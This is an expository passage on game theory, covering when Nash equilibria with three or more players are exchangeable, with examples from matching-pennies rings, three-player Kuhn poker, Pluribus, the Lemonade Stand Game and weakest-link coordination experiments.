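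In this model, the equilibria are the solutions of a system of linear equations, Ax = b. The matrix A contains everyone's payoffs from everyone else, and since one player's gain is another's loss, swapping its rows and columns reverses the sign of every entry. Swapping rows and columns never changes a matrix's determinant, but reversing every entry's sign also reverses the determinant's sign if the number of rows is odd. In that case, the determinant of A equals its own negative, so it is zero and the system can't have exactly one solution.

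The condition on a single player's share comes from counting equations. A player's numbers appear only in the equations that make the other players indifferent. If that player has more than half of the total dimension, there are too few of these equations to determine them all.

A player with two actions has only one free probability, because the two probabilities add up to 1. Three players with two actions each therefore have a total dimension of 3. Because 3 is odd, such a game can't have a unique equilibrium in which everyone uses both actions. Changing the stakes of the ring game doesn't make its equilibrium unique. If Ann and Ben play for 2 instead of 1, the equilibria are the profiles in which Ann and Ben choose heads with the same probability and Cara's probability of heads is twice as far from 1/2, in the same direction. In one such equilibrium, Ann and Ben choose heads with probability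 3/4 and Cara chooses heads for certain.

Four players with two actions each have an even total dimension, but a ring of four with equal stakes still has many equilibria. This exception depends on the exact payoffs. If we double the stake between any two neighbours, the only equilibrium is for everyone to toss a fair coin.

Bailey's conditions apply less directly to equilibria in which some actions have probability zero. An action that nobody would use is not counted, so a game with an odd total number of actions may still have a unique equilibrium, and one with an even total may have several.

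Bailey also asked which of many equilibria players reach if each continuously shifts their strategy in the direction that currently raises their payoff. In the ring game, p then changes at a rate proportional to q − r, q at a rate proportional to r − p, and r at a rate proportional to p − q. These rates add to zero, so the average of the three probabilities never changes. If the players start at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, their strategies circle forever around the equilibrium where all three probabilities are 0.3, but each player's average over time approaches 0.3. Bailey proved in general that the average over time approaches the equilibrium closest to the starting point. The proof assumes that strategies have no upper or lower limits, which makes no difference here because the probabilities never get near 0 or 1.

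So players who learn together arrive at strategies that fit together. But suppose a second group starts at 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and therefore averages 0.5. If Ann from the first group joins Ben and Cara from the second, and all three use their averages, Ben could gain 0.4 by always choosing heads, and Cara could gain 0.4 by always choosing tails.

### Games in which one player's gain hurts everyone else

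Kats and Thisse (1992), in *Unilaterally competitive games*, proved that equilibria are exchangeable in games where a player's change of strategy helps that player exactly when it hurts each of the others. One of De Wolf's examples is based on a public good where each contribution costs the contributor more than it returns to them, so anyone who contributes less gains and everyone else loses.

De Wolf's proof of exchangeability begins by showing that an equilibrium strategy guarantees its player the equilibrium payoff. With two players, if the opponent could push the player below that payoff by changing strategy, the opponent would gain from the change, which is impossible in an equilibrium. De Wolf extends this argument to more players one at a time. It follows that every equilibrium strategy is a max-min strategy and that each player gets the same payoff in every equilibrium.

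Now take an equilibrium with at least three players and replace one player's strategy with another of that player's max-min strategies. The player's payoff can't rise, because the original profile was an equilibrium, and can't fall, because the new strategy guarantees the same amount. Since this player's payoff hasn't changed, nobody else's has either. Suppose a second player then switches too. The first player's max-min strategy and the remaining players' equilibrium strategies still guarantee their payoffs, so none of them ends up worse off. The second player therefore can't end up better off, so the profile before the second switch was an equilibrium. Repeating the replacement for each player shows that any combination of max-min strategies is an equilibrium.

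The ring game is not unilaterally competitive. In a unilaterally competitive game, if a player changes strategy and their own payoff stays the same, everyone else's payoff must stay the same too. But if Ben and Cara both choose heads in the ring game and Ann switches from heads to tails, Ann still gets 0, while Ben's payoff rises from 0 to 2 and Cara's falls from 0 to −2. The three-player chain isn't unilaterally competitive either, because Ben can move money from Ann to Cara by changing his strategy, without affecting his own payoff.

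The class also becomes very restrictive when players can use mixed strategies. De Wolf gives a three-player game that satisfies the condition only when everyone uses pure strategies. If the second player tosses a coin and the third chooses a particular action, the first player expects 4.5 from either action, but the second player expects 3.5 or 5.5 depending on which action the first player takes. De Wolf reports that, with mixed strategies allowed, a unilaterally competitive game with more than two players must contain a dominated action if all but one of the players have exactly two actions. Kats and Thisse's result is therefore useful mainly for games with dominated actions.

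### Exchangeability between some of the players

Even if a game's equilibria are not exchangeable, some of its players may be interchangeable in Naumov and Protzman's weaker sense, which lets the other players adjust their strategies. In the ring of three, no two players are interchangeable even in this sense, because any two of them must use the same probability in equilibrium.

In a ring of four with equal stakes, each player wants to match the next player round and differ from the previous one. A player is indifferent if these two neighbours use the same probability, and an argument like the one for three players shows that they must do so in every equilibrium. Opposite players must therefore use the same probability, even though they never play against each other. The two opposite pairs can choose their probabilities independently. Two neighbours can therefore take their strategies from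 different equilibria and still be part of an equilibrium, but two opposite players can do so only if their probabilities are equal.

Naumov and Protzman constructed an endless row of players with a similar pattern. Each player chooses 0, 1, 2 or a way to play matching pennies with both neighbours. If a player's two neighbours choose numbers that don't fit together, the player prefers to play matching pennies, which makes the neighbours prefer it too. Matching pennies has no equilibrium in pure strategies, so in a pure equilibrium everyone chooses a number, and every player's two neighbours choose numbers that fit together. Adjacent players are interchangeable, but players two places apart are not.

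Naumov and Protzman (2014) explain in *Conditional Interchangeability of Nash Equilibria* that the definition extends to groups of players. Two groups are interchangeable if, for any equilibria X and Y, there is an equilibrium in which the first group acts as in X and the second as in Y. In *On interchangeability of Nash equilibria in multi-player strategic games*, Naumov and Nicholls found a complete set of rules for reasoning about this relation, which are the same as the rules for independence in probability theory. For instance, if Ann is interchangeable with Ben, and Ann and Ben together are interchangeable with Cara, then Ann is interchangeable with Ben and Cara together.

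Equilibria can fail to be exchangeable even when the choices of every two players are, just as events can be pairwise independent without being independent. Suppose three players each choose 0 or 1, and each gets 1 if the sum is even and 0 otherwise. The pure-strategy equilibria are the four profiles with an even sum. Whatever two players choose, the third can make the sum even, so any two players' choices from different equilibria are part of some equilibrium. But the equilibria are not exchangeable, because changing one player's choice in any of them makes the sum odd.

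Exchangeability follows different rules in zero-sum games. *Strict equilibria interchangeability in multi-player zero-sum games* (Naumov and Simonelli, 2014) studies those rules for strict equilibria, in which any player who switched strategies alone would do worse. The ring game has no strict equilibria, because every player is indifferent between strategies in each of its equilibria.

Naumov and Protzman also considered what happens if one player publicly commits to a strategy. In one of their examples, three players each choose a whole number and get a dollar each if the numbers are all odd or all even. If one player commits to an even number, it is an equilibrium for the other two to choose even numbers and earn a dollar each. But it is also an equilibrium for both to choose odd numbers and earn nothing, because neither can earn the dollar by switching alone and the player who committed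 can no longer switch.

If one player in a three-player zero-sum polymatrix game publicly commits to a strategy, the other two players' equilibria are always exchangeable. The committed player has no choice left to make and is like a bystander who exchanges payoffs with each of the others separately. In the ring game, if Cara commits to tossing a fair coin, the only equilibrium for Ann and Ben is to toss fair coins too. If she commits to heads instead, Ben chooses heads and Ann is indifferent between heads and tails. Cara then loses 2 if Ann chooses tails.

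## Poker with three and six players

Poker is a zero-sum game, since the players can only win chips from one another. Its equilibria are therefore exchangeable when there are two players. The ring of matching pennies shows that the equilibria of a zero-sum game with three or more players may not be exchangeable, and this happens even in a very small poker game.

### Three-player Kuhn poker

Kuhn poker is a tiny version of poker that Harold Kuhn analysed for two players in 1950. The three-player version uses four cards, numbered 1 to 4. Each player puts one chip into the pot and receives one card, which the others can't see. Players 1, 2 and 3 act in that order. Until someone bets, a player can either check, which means adding no chips, or bet one more chip. After a bet, each of the other two players in turn must either call, by adding a chip, or fold, which gives up any claim to the pot.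 Nobody can raise. The player with the highest card among those who haven't folded wins the pot.

Each player can face four betting situations with each of the four cards, so a strategy profile consists of 48 probabilities. Szafron, Gibson and Sturtevant (2013), in *A Parameterized Family of Equilibrium Profiles for Three-Player Kuhn Poker*, showed that avoiding obvious mistakes determines 21 of them. For example, a player should always call with a 4 and never with a 1. They found values for the rest by examining the results of several runs of a learning algorithm, then proved that the resulting profiles are equilibria. They left open whether the game has other equilibria.

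In the simplest of these equilibria, players 1 and 2 never bet. After two checks, player 3 always bets with a 4 and bluffs half the time with a 2. Player 1 calls only with a 4. If player 1 folds, player 2 always calls with a 4 and calls half the time with a 3. Players 1 and 2 each lose 1/48 of a chip per hand on average, and player 3, who has the advantage of acting last, wins 1/24.

### Moving chips between the other two players

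In other equilibria, player 2 sometimes bets. Suppose player 2 bets half the time with a 4 and bluffs a quarter of the time with a 2. Neither change affects player 2's own expected payoff.

When player 2 holds the 2, at least one opponent always has a higher card, so checking loses 1 chip. Betting wins 2 chips if player 1 has the 1 and player 3 has the 3, because both fold. It breaks even on average if player 1 has the 3 and player 3 has the 1, because player 1 calls half the time. In the other four possible deals, someone has the 4 and calls, so player 2 loses 2 chips. Over the six deals, betting loses an average of 1 chip, the same as checking.

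When player 2 holds the 4, they are sure to win the pot and can win at most one extra chip. Betting wins it from player 1 if player 1 calls with a 3, and checking wins it from player 3 if player 3 bluffs with a 2. The call and the bluff are equally likely, so betting with the 4 instead of checking moves chips from player 1 to player 3. Bluffing with the 2 moves chips at the same rate in the other direction, but player 2 has to bet with the 4 twice as often as with the 2 to keep player 1 indifferent about calling with a 3. Overall, player 1 loses another 1/96 of a chip per hand and player 3 gains it.

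For the whole family, let β be player 2's probability of bluffing with a 1 or with a 2, whichever is larger. It can be anything from 0 to 1/4, and the expected payoffs are

player 1: −(1/2 + β)/24, player 2: −1/48, player 3: (1 + β)/24.

Player 1 never bets first in any of these equilibria, and can do nothing to stop the transfer without losing more.

### Players who follow different equilibria

Player 3's probabilities of bluffing with a 1 and with a 2 add up to 1/2 in every equilibrium of the family, but the split varies. In an example from Szafron and colleagues, player 2 follows an equilibrium where player 3 bluffs only with the 1, while player 3 follows one where player 3 bluffs only with the 2. The table compares the expected payoffs in this example with the equilibrium payoffs, in chips per hand.

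| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibria with β = 0 | −1/48 | −1/48 | 1/24 |
| Equilibria with β = 1/4 | −1/32 | −1/48 | 5/96 |
| Recombined profile | −1/48 | −1/32 | 5/96 |

Player 2 is following an equilibrium with β = 1/4. Compared with that equilibrium, player 2 loses 1/96 and player 1 gains it.

Player 2's strategy calls an eighth of the time with a 2 if player 3 bets and player 1 folds. This makes sense if player 3 might be bluffing with a 1. But if player 3 bluffs only with the 2, and player 2 holds that card, then player 3 bets only with a 4, so calling loses an extra chip. This situation arises in 2 of the 24 possible deals, so player 2 loses an average of 2/24 × 1/8 = 1/96 of a chip per deal. Player 2 could avoid this loss by folding the 2, so the recombined profile is not an equilibrium.

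Player 1 could gain even more by switching. In equilibrium, player 1 doesn't bluff because player 2 or player 3 would call often enough with a 3. Their probabilities of calling with a 3 must add up to at least 1/2, but different equilibria split this total differently. In the recombined profile, the probabilities are 0 and 1/4, so player 1 could gain 1/12 of a chip per hand by betting with every 1 and every 2.

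### Which strategies are safe

Szafron and colleagues also asked which strategies guarantee each player the most if all three choose from the family. Player 1 has no choice. Player 2 can guarantee −1/48 by bluffing equally often with the 1 and the 2, because the equilibria in which player 2 does this never require calling with a 2. Player 3 can guarantee 1/24 by bluffing only with the 2. The paper's payoff formula implies that player 3's other strategies in the family also guarantee 1/24, so only player 2's guarantee depends on which strategy it chooses.

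These guarantees don't apply if player 1 leaves the family and starts betting. If player 2 never bluffs and player 3 bluffs only with the 2, as the advice allows, their probabilities of calling player 1's bet when they hold a 3 must add up to exactly 1/2. If each relies on the other to call, neither does, and player 1 can gain 1/6 of a chip per hand by betting with every 1 and every 2. If each calls half the time, player 1 can gain 1/24 by betting with the 4.

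Even so, an equilibrium strategy can do well in practice. *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (Ganzfried, Nowak and Pinales, 2018) tested two of the safe strategies against ten programs from a class project, which used methods ranging from fixed rules to neural networks. Every group of three programs played ten matches of 3,000 hands in each of the six seating orders, with the same cards dealt to each seat. Both equilibrium strategies finished first, with total winnings of about 281,000 chips. The next best program won 254,000.

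The winners probably owed much of their success to weak opponents, since the worst program lost more than 950,000 chips. We can therefore learn little from the experiment about what happens when good players follow different equilibria. Ganzfried and colleagues also caution that they tested only one game. But their result counts against the view that equilibrium strategies are useless with three players, because a strategy that avoids mistakes can profit from opponents' mistakes even without any guarantee.

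### Different pots and simpler rules

Billingham's *Simplified three player Kuhn poker* (2017) varies the pot size and allows only player 3 to bet. With a pot of 5, player 3 can shift winnings between the other two without leaving equilibrium. With any pot above about 6.8, player 1 can shift winnings from player 2 to player 3. If the players rotate seats over many hands, two of them could use this to ally against the third.

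Billingham also studied a version with even fewer choices. Player 3 may bluff only with the 1. Player 1 may call with a 3, with some probability c. If player 1 folds, player 2 always calls with a 3 and may call with a 2, with some probability d. When player 3 bluffs, at least one opponent is sure to call unless player 1 has the 3 and player 2 has the 2. With a pot of 8, the bluff therefore costs 1 chip in five of the six possible deals. In the sixth, it wins 8 if both opponents fold and loses 1 otherwise. Player 3 is indifferent about bluffing if

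9(1 − c)(1 − d) − 1 = 5, so (1 − c)(1 − d) = 2/3.

The game has three equilibria, which differ in who catches bluffs. Only player 2 does in the first (c = 0, d = 1/3), only player 1 does in the second (c = 1/3, d = 0), and both do in the third (c = 1/5, d = 1/6).

Billingham found that for pots above 7, the one of their three equilibrium strategies that gives each of these two players the best worst-case payoff is the one that leaves calling to the other. If both play safe in this way, their strategies don't fit together, because neither calls and player 3 can win an average of half a chip per bluff.

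*Full street simplified three player Kuhn poker* (Billingham, 2017) covers a version in which all three players may bet, but anyone with the lowest card must check or fold. For each of three ranges of pot size, the game has three separate equilibria. With the usual pot of 3, player 2 can again move chips between the other two players, and the possible payoffs are the same ones that Szafron and colleagues found. Player 2 can't do this if the pot is slightly larger or smaller. In the original game, too, this freedom may depend on the pot being exactly three times the size of a bet.

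Billingham then modelled players who gradually shift their probabilities towards whatever currently earns more. Depending on the pot, their strategies moved in cycles or varied chaotically for a long time, and they never settled at an equilibrium. Average winnings still stayed close to those of one of the equilibria.

### Pluribus and six-player poker

In *Superhuman AI for Multiplayer Poker*, Brown and Sandholm (2019) described Pluribus, a program they built to beat strong human players at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker in which players can bet any amount they have. They did not aim for an equilibrium because equilibria are hard to compute with more than two players, and because even if each player could compute one, their strategies might come from different equilibria.

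Computing equilibria is still hard. In *Variable Bound Tightening for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*, Ganzfried (2026) solved the full three-player Kuhn game in under 17 seconds, after an earlier version of the method had failed to do so in 24 hours. Adding a single card makes the game much harder. In *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*, Ganzfried (2026) knew of no exact method that can solve the five-card version, so he reduced the Nash gap step by step until no player could gain more than 0.0016 chips per hand by changing strategy alone. Both methods find a single equilibrium, or something close to one, but don't show whether other players will use it.

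Pluribus learned a complete strategy, called the blueprint, by playing against copies of itself, starting with random play. After each simulated hand, the program compared the result with what one player's other actions would have earned, and gave more weight to actions that would have done better. This method is a form of *counterfactual regret minimisation*, whose average strategies are guaranteed to approach an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games but not in games with more players. To keep the calculation manageable, the program considered only a few bet sizes and treated similar hands as identical. Training took eight days on one 64-core server and cost an estimated $144.

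During play, Pluribus used the blueprint mainly in the first round of betting and then searched for a better strategy. Looking a few moves ahead is difficult in poker because the value of a position depends on how everyone will play afterwards. The search therefore allowed each player to continue with the blueprint or with one of three variants, biased towards folding, calling or raising. Pluribus also computed how it would play every hand it might be holding, so that its bets wouldn't reveal its cards.

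In one experiment, Pluribus played 10,000 hands against groups of five professionals and won 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 25. The big blind is a forced bet that sets the scale of the game. Brown and Sandholm considered the win rate very high. In another experiment, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus, and the program won 32 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 15.

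These results show that a strategy can beat experts without any known guarantee, but not why that worked so well in poker. This may be because players often fold until only two remain. The chips already in the pot are then fixed, so the rest of the hand resembles a two-player zero-sum game. The resemblance isn't perfect, because what the two believe about each other's cards depends on how everyone played earlier. Learning by self-play has been less reliable in the board game Diplomacy, where players need each other's support.

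In Liar's Poker, another bluffing game, players bid on how often a digit appears in everyone's hidden hands combined. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) describes Solly, a program that played the game about as well as people who had played for high stakes on Wall Street in the 1980s and 1990s. The paper gives the same two reasons for caution about equilibrium with several players, that it is hard to find and that it may not win if the others aren't playing it.

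### The Lemonade Stand Game

Brown and Sandholm illustrated the problem of players choosing equilibria separately with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which three players each pick a point on a circle and want to be far from the others. They wrote that the players are in equilibrium when they are evenly spaced. There are infinitely many such arrangements, one for each rotation of the circle, so players who each choose one at random will almost never end up evenly spaced.

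This description is right if a player's payoff is the distance to the nearest opponent, but the game comes from a tournament with a different rule. *The Lemonade Stand Game Competition* (Zinkevich, Bowling and Wunder, 2011) explains that rule. The players set up stands at any of twelve spots around an island, arranged like the hours on a clock, and customers go to the nearest stand. Each player earns the sum of the distances to the next stand clockwise and anticlockwise. With stands at 3, 6 and 10 o'clock, the payoffs are 8, 7 and 9. If two stands share a spot, their owners get 6 each and the third player gets 12. If all three share a spot, each player gets 8. The payoffs always add up to 24.

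Under this rule, many uneven arrangements are equilibria. Suppose first that players can choose any point on the circle. The other two stands divide the circle into two arcs, and a player earns the length of the arc that contains their own stand. Moving within that arc does not change the player's earnings, and moving to the other arc helps only if it is longer. An arrangement is therefore an equilibrium exactly when none of the three gaps between neighbouring stands is more than half the circle.

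If three players choose points independently and uniformly, the probability that no gap is more than half the circle is 1/4. Going clockwise, the gap that ends at a given stand is more than half the circle when the other two stands both lie in the half-circle clockwise from that stand. This has probability 1/4 for each stand and can't be true of two stands at once, so the probability that some gap is too long is 3/4. Players who choose separately are therefore much more likely to reach an equilibrium than Brown and Sandholm's description suggests, but they still usually fail.

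With twelve spots, the chance of an equilibrium is a little higher. Sykulski, Chapman and colleagues, in *EA2*, counted 53 pure-strategy equilibria with one player's spot fixed. The other two players have 144 possible pairs of spots, so random choices give an equilibrium about 37% of the time. When they don't, a player can do very badly. With stands at 1, 2 and 3 o'clock, the middle player gets only 2 but could get 10 by moving to the other side of the island.

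### How the winning programs coordinated

In the tournament, the same three programs played 100 rounds in a row. They couldn't communicate, but they could see where everyone had set up in earlier rounds. Two players can do well by setting up directly opposite each other. The third player then gets 6 at every spot, and the pair share the other 18. Every such arrangement is an equilibrium of the single round, so once two players have coordinated, the third can't move play out of equilibrium. But like player 2 in Kuhn poker, the third player can shift payoff between the other two without changing its own. If the pair are at 12 and 6 o'clock, they get 8 and 10 when the third player sets up at 2 o'clock, and 6 and 12 when it sets up at 12.

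Two players can form a pair if one stays in place and the other moves to the opposite spot, but they have to settle who does which. If both stay, they may never end up opposite each other, and if both move, they may keep missing each other. EA2, the program that won the first tournament, measured how closely each opponent's past behaviour resembled staying put or moving opposite someone else, and then usually took the complementary role. If its two opponents paired up, it tried to separate them by first choosing the same spot as one of them, which lowered that player's payoff, and then moving to encourage that player to become its partner.

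EA2 earned an average of 8.62 per round. A program that stayed in one place unless its payoff fell too low averaged 8.52, and one that chose at random averaged only 6.99. A program that never moved was predictable and therefore easy to coordinate with, and in experiments before the tournament it had beaten a variety of more sophisticated programs.

Zinkevich and colleagues report that two players were opposite each other in 67.6% of rounds in the first tournament and 96.7% in the second, compared with about 22.9% for random choices. Programs that different teams wrote separately could thus learn to coordinate even though the game's equilibria are not exchangeable, but they needed repeated rounds to do so.

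Coordination also became harder for the winning team when the third and fourth tournaments used more general versions of the game. In *Winning, and losing, the Lemonade Stand Game* (Chapman), a member of the team attributes both its early success and its later failure to how well its models predicted opponents. He concludes that accurate predictions matter more than a realistic account of how the opponents think.

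## The weakest-link game: how groups of people settle on an equilibrium

In the Lemonade Stand tournament, programs that faced each other for 100 rounds learned to coordinate. Groups of people who play a game repeatedly also tend to reach an equilibrium, but it may be the worst one. The best-known evidence is in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990).

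### Seven equilibria that everyone ranks alike

Each member of a group chooses an effort from 1 to 7 without seeing what the others choose. In dollars, a player then earns

0.60 + 0.20 × lowest effort in the group − 0.10 × own effort.

The game resembles team production in which the slowest worker holds everyone up, so any effort above the lowest is wasted. The table shows some of the payoffs.

| Own effort | Lowest is 7 | Lowest is 5 | Lowest is 3 | Lowest is 1 |
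|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.30 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 5 | – | 1.10 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 3 | – | – | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 1 | – | – | – | 0.70 |

Suppose everyone chooses the same effort. Raising effort by one step costs a player another 0.10 and brings no gain, while lowering it by one step saves 0.10 but loses 0.20, because the group's lowest effort falls too. Everyone choosing the same effort is therefore an equilibrium at each of the seven levels. There are no other pure-strategy equilibria, because anyone above the lowest effort would gain by lowering theirs to match it.

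All the players rank these equilibria in the same order, from 1.30 each at effort 7 down to 0.70 each at effort 1. But the equilibria are not exchangeable. If some players take effort 7 from one equilibrium and the rest take effort 3 from another, those at 7 earn 0.50 and those at 3 earn 0.90, so a player at 7 could gain 0.40 by switching to 3.

The players agree on which equilibrium is best, unlike the couple in the battle of the sexes, and the payoffs single out one equilibrium, unlike those in Nash's third example. The only reason to choose less than 7 is doubt about what the others will do.

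### How much confidence effort 7 requires

Choosing a number one step higher costs 0.10 and brings in 0.20 if everyone else chooses at least as high a number, so it is worth doing if the probability of that is more than 1/2. That probability depends on one other person in a pair and on 15 others in a group of 16. If each of those 15 independently chooses either 7 or 1, a player should choose 7 only if each of them chooses 7 with a probability of at least 95.5%.

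Effort 1 is the max-min strategy, since it earns 0.70 whatever the others do, while effort 7 guarantees only 0.10. Unlike in Nash's fifth example, the max-min strategies here form an equilibrium, but that equilibrium is the worst of the seven.

Risk dominance favours equilibria that are safer when players are unsure what others will do, and the equilibrium it selects depends on the size of the group. It selects effort 1 in the experiment's large groups and effort 4 in pairs, according to *Comparing Models of Strategic Thinking* (Costa-Gomes, Crawford and Iriberri, 2008). If a partner is equally likely to choose any of the seven efforts, the chance that they choose at least 4 is 4/7, but the chance of at least 5 is only 3/7, so the best reply is 4. With 14 other people choosing the same way, the chance that all of them choose at least 2 is about 12%, so the best reply is 1.

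### What people chose

The participants were 107 students in seven groups of 14 to 16. They played ten rounds, could not talk, and after each round learned only the lowest effort in their group. In the first round, they chose as follows.

| Effort | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 33 | 10 | 34 | 18 | 5 | 5 | 2 |

Most people started fairly high, but a large group is likely to include someone who didn't. If we draw the other 14 members of a group at random from these choices, there is a 77% chance that they all chose at least 2 and a 39% chance that they all chose at least 3. The best reply was therefore 2, whereas it would have been 5 against a single partner drawn from the same choices.

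Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, reports that by the tenth round 72% of the players had come down to effort 1, and it was the most common choice in every group.

Most of the groups then played a version in which effort cost nothing, so choosing 7 could never lower a player's payoff. In the first round of this version 84% chose 7, and by the fifth round 96% did, so the players evidently understood the payoffs. But when the cost of effort returned, 84% of them moved to effort 1 within five rounds, even though they had just seen almost everyone choose 7.

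Some of the students later played the original game in pairs. Efforts showed no clear trend among those who got a new partner each round, but 90% of those who kept the same partner reached effort 7 within seven rounds. In the final round, the average effort was about 6.4 in fixed pairs and 1.7 in the large groups. Marc Knez and Colin Camerer (1994) found final averages of about 4 in groups of three and about 1.5 in groups of six.

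A player with a fixed partner can gain by choosing high effort first. If the partner is at 1, choosing 7 for one round earns 0.10 instead of 0.70. If the partner then follows, both earn 1.30 in every later round, so the first player recovers the loss in one round. When partners change, someone else gets the benefit. In a large group, one person's high effort achieves nothing unless everyone else follows, and when players learned only the lowest effort, the others could not see it.

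### Payoff dominance at the start, caution at the end

Payoff dominance, which selects the equilibrium that is best for everyone, predicts effort 7 in all these versions. It predicts poorly where large groups end up, but does better at describing how they start. Costa-Gomes and colleagues compared several theories with the first-round choices, allowing for random errors. Payoff dominance fitted at least as well as risk dominance or max-min play in every version they studied. In the large groups, the other two fitted no better than assuming random choice.

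They also found that people seem to think of the rest of the group as a single person. Someone in a group of 15 who does this will underestimate how low the lowest of the other 14 efforts is likely to be, which may be why the first choices were so high. People needn't be especially cautious for their choices to fall later, because someone who has just seen a lowest effort of 2 has good evidence that choosing 7 will earn less than choosing a lower number.

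The cost of effort also affects behaviour, although it doesn't change the equilibria. *The Focal Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2023) describes a two-player game from 2001 in which players choose efforts between 110 and 170.

Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt, who ran that game, paid each player the lower of the two efforts minus a fixed fraction of the player's own. When the fraction was 0.1, players coordinated well on 170, but when it was 0.9, about half of them chose 110. A higher effort raises a player's expected earnings only if the partner matches it with a probability above that fraction, so players in the second version need to be far more confident in their partners. In *An experimental study of costly coordination*, Goeree and Holt (2005) again found that players who changed partners each round chose lower efforts when effort cost more.

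### How learning produces a fit

Players can reach an equilibrium just by responding to what they have seen, as in Nash's "mass action" interpretation. Costa-Gomes and colleagues note that even people who don't know they are playing a game can usually learn an equilibrium by repeating choices that have earned high payoffs.

In the weakest-link game, this process pulls large groups toward lower effort. If one player goes below the rest, everyone else has a reason to follow, but nobody has a reason to follow a player who goes above the rest, so moving up a step would require everyone to do so at once. Suppose that after a round with a lowest effort of 4, most people choose 4 but a few choose 3 or 5. The lowest effort is now 3, and it can fall again in the same way. Among randomly matched pairs, a step in either direction becomes worthwhile once about half the population has taken it, which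 fits the lack of a clear trend.

Van Huyck and colleagues also ran a game in which the median effort mattered instead of the lowest. In groups of nine, each player earned

0.60 + 0.10 × median − 0.05 × (median − own effort)².

Every common effort is again an equilibrium, and 7 is again the best. But if everyone has settled on the same effort, one person can't move the median. Crawford reports that, with three minor exceptions, the groups converged completely within five or ten rounds to an equilibrium that depended on their first median. A group that starts with a median of 4 therefore tends to stay there, with each member earning 1.00, while members of a group that starts at 5 tend to earn 1.10 each.

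These equilibria aren't exchangeable either, but one player who follows a different equilibrium does little harm. If a player from a group that settled on 5 joins a group that settled on 4 and keeps choosing 5, they earn 0.95 instead of 1.00, and the others lose nothing. In the weakest-link game, a player who joins a group that settled on 7 and keeps choosing 1, as their old group did, lowers everyone else's payoff by 1.20.

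Crawford (1997), in *Learning Dynamics, Lock-In, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games*, compares learning-based explanations with traditional theories of equilibrium selection. A theory based only on how the equilibria rank can't explain why fixed pairs settled on 7 and large groups on 1 with the same payoff table.

Learning doesn't always lead people to strategies that fit together. In one of Crawford's examples, two drivers meet at an intersection and do well only if one goes and the other stops. If drivers from a large population meet at random and can't tell their roles apart, the population settles with half the drivers going and half stopping, so only half of the meetings turn out well. A shared signal, such as a traffic light, solves the problem.

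### Messages before play

In *The effects of costless pre-play communication*, Blume and Ortmann (2007) let people send messages before playing the weakest-link game with the original payoffs. Groups of nine played eight rounds, four groups without messages and eight with them. In the groups with messages, everyone sent a number from 1 to 7 before each round to indicate what they planned to choose, and the group saw how many people had sent each number. The messages made it easier to coordinate on the best equilibrium. People often chose the number they had announced, though the members of a group did not all send the same number.

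Theory gives only mixed support for this result. A player who announces 7 and expects the others to believe it has a good reason to choose 7. But Aumann's objection to promises in the stag hunt also applies here, because a player who intends to choose 1 loses nothing by announcing 7.

Agranov surveys experiments of this kind in *Communication in Games*. In two-player stag hunts where both players benefit equally from the better equilibrium, a message from one player is highly effective. Messages from both can also work, but the results vary more. Messages help much less if only one player gains from the better equilibrium. There is not yet enough evidence to tell which form of communication works best in weakest-link games. Messages seem to help more on average with two players than with many, but this compares results from different studies.

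When players prefer different equilibria, it matters who speaks. Agranov describes a 1989 experiment by Russell Cooper and colleagues on the battle of the sexes game.

| Who could send a message | Pairs that reached a pure equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 48% |
| Both players | 55% |
| One player | 95% |

If both players announce their own favourite equilibrium, they are no closer to agreement, but if only one can speak, the other can go along. One-way communication also helps in a game where a group of three needs one volunteer for a costly task. The person who could send a message usually said they would not volunteer, which prompted one of the others to do it, and the sender got all the benefit.

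A leader can't always get a large group to coordinate on high effort. Dong, Montero and Possajennikov (2015) studied leadership in a weakest-link game, where coordination is more likely to fail when there are more players and effort costs more. They attribute the failures that persist under a leader to followers who don't follow. One such person is enough to keep the group's lowest effort down.

### Growth, incentives and choice of partners

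Since pairs coordinate well and large groups don't, Roberto Weber (2006) started with small groups that had coordinated successfully and gradually added people who knew the group's history. Some of the resulting large groups kept choosing high efforts, unlike groups that started large. The newcomers knew that the others had been choosing high efforts, so they had a reason to do the same.

*One Step at a Time* (2020) tests a similar idea by varying the stakes instead of the size of the group. In each round, every player contributes either a fixed amount (the stake) or nothing. If everyone contributes, each player gets back twice the stake. Otherwise, those who contributed lose their stake. Groups whose stakes rose slowly coordinated better at high stakes than groups that started with high stakes or jumped to them.

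Jordi Brandts and David Cooper (2006) raised the reward for coordination in groups that had become stuck at low effort. Effort rose, though large increases in the reward worked no better than small ones. Effort mostly stayed high after the reward fell again, whereas in the 1990 experiment it collapsed in large groups as soon as it became costly again. Brandts and Cooper's groups were smaller, which probably helped. Their members had also seen each other choose high effort when it was costly, which is better evidence of what people will do than seeing them choose 7 when effort cost nothing.

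Charging people to play can also help. In the median game, groups reached the best equilibrium when they had to bid for the right to take part. Someone who paid 1.10 for a round would lose money at the equilibrium that pays 1.00, and can expect that the others don't intend to lose money either.

Another approach is to let people choose whom they play with. Riedl, Rohde and Strobel found that this led to the best equilibrium regardless of group size and raised total welfare by 40 to 60%. In early rounds, people who chose high effort excluded those who chose low effort, and the excluded players then learned to raise theirs. Exclusion removes the main difficulty of the original game, which is that the others can't escape the effects of one person's low effort.

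Having small teams make the decisions may also help. In experiments with 1,101 participants, teams of three coordinated with other teams much more efficiently than individuals did with other individuals (Feri, Irlenbusch and Sutter, 2010, *Efficiency Gains from Team-Based Coordination*).

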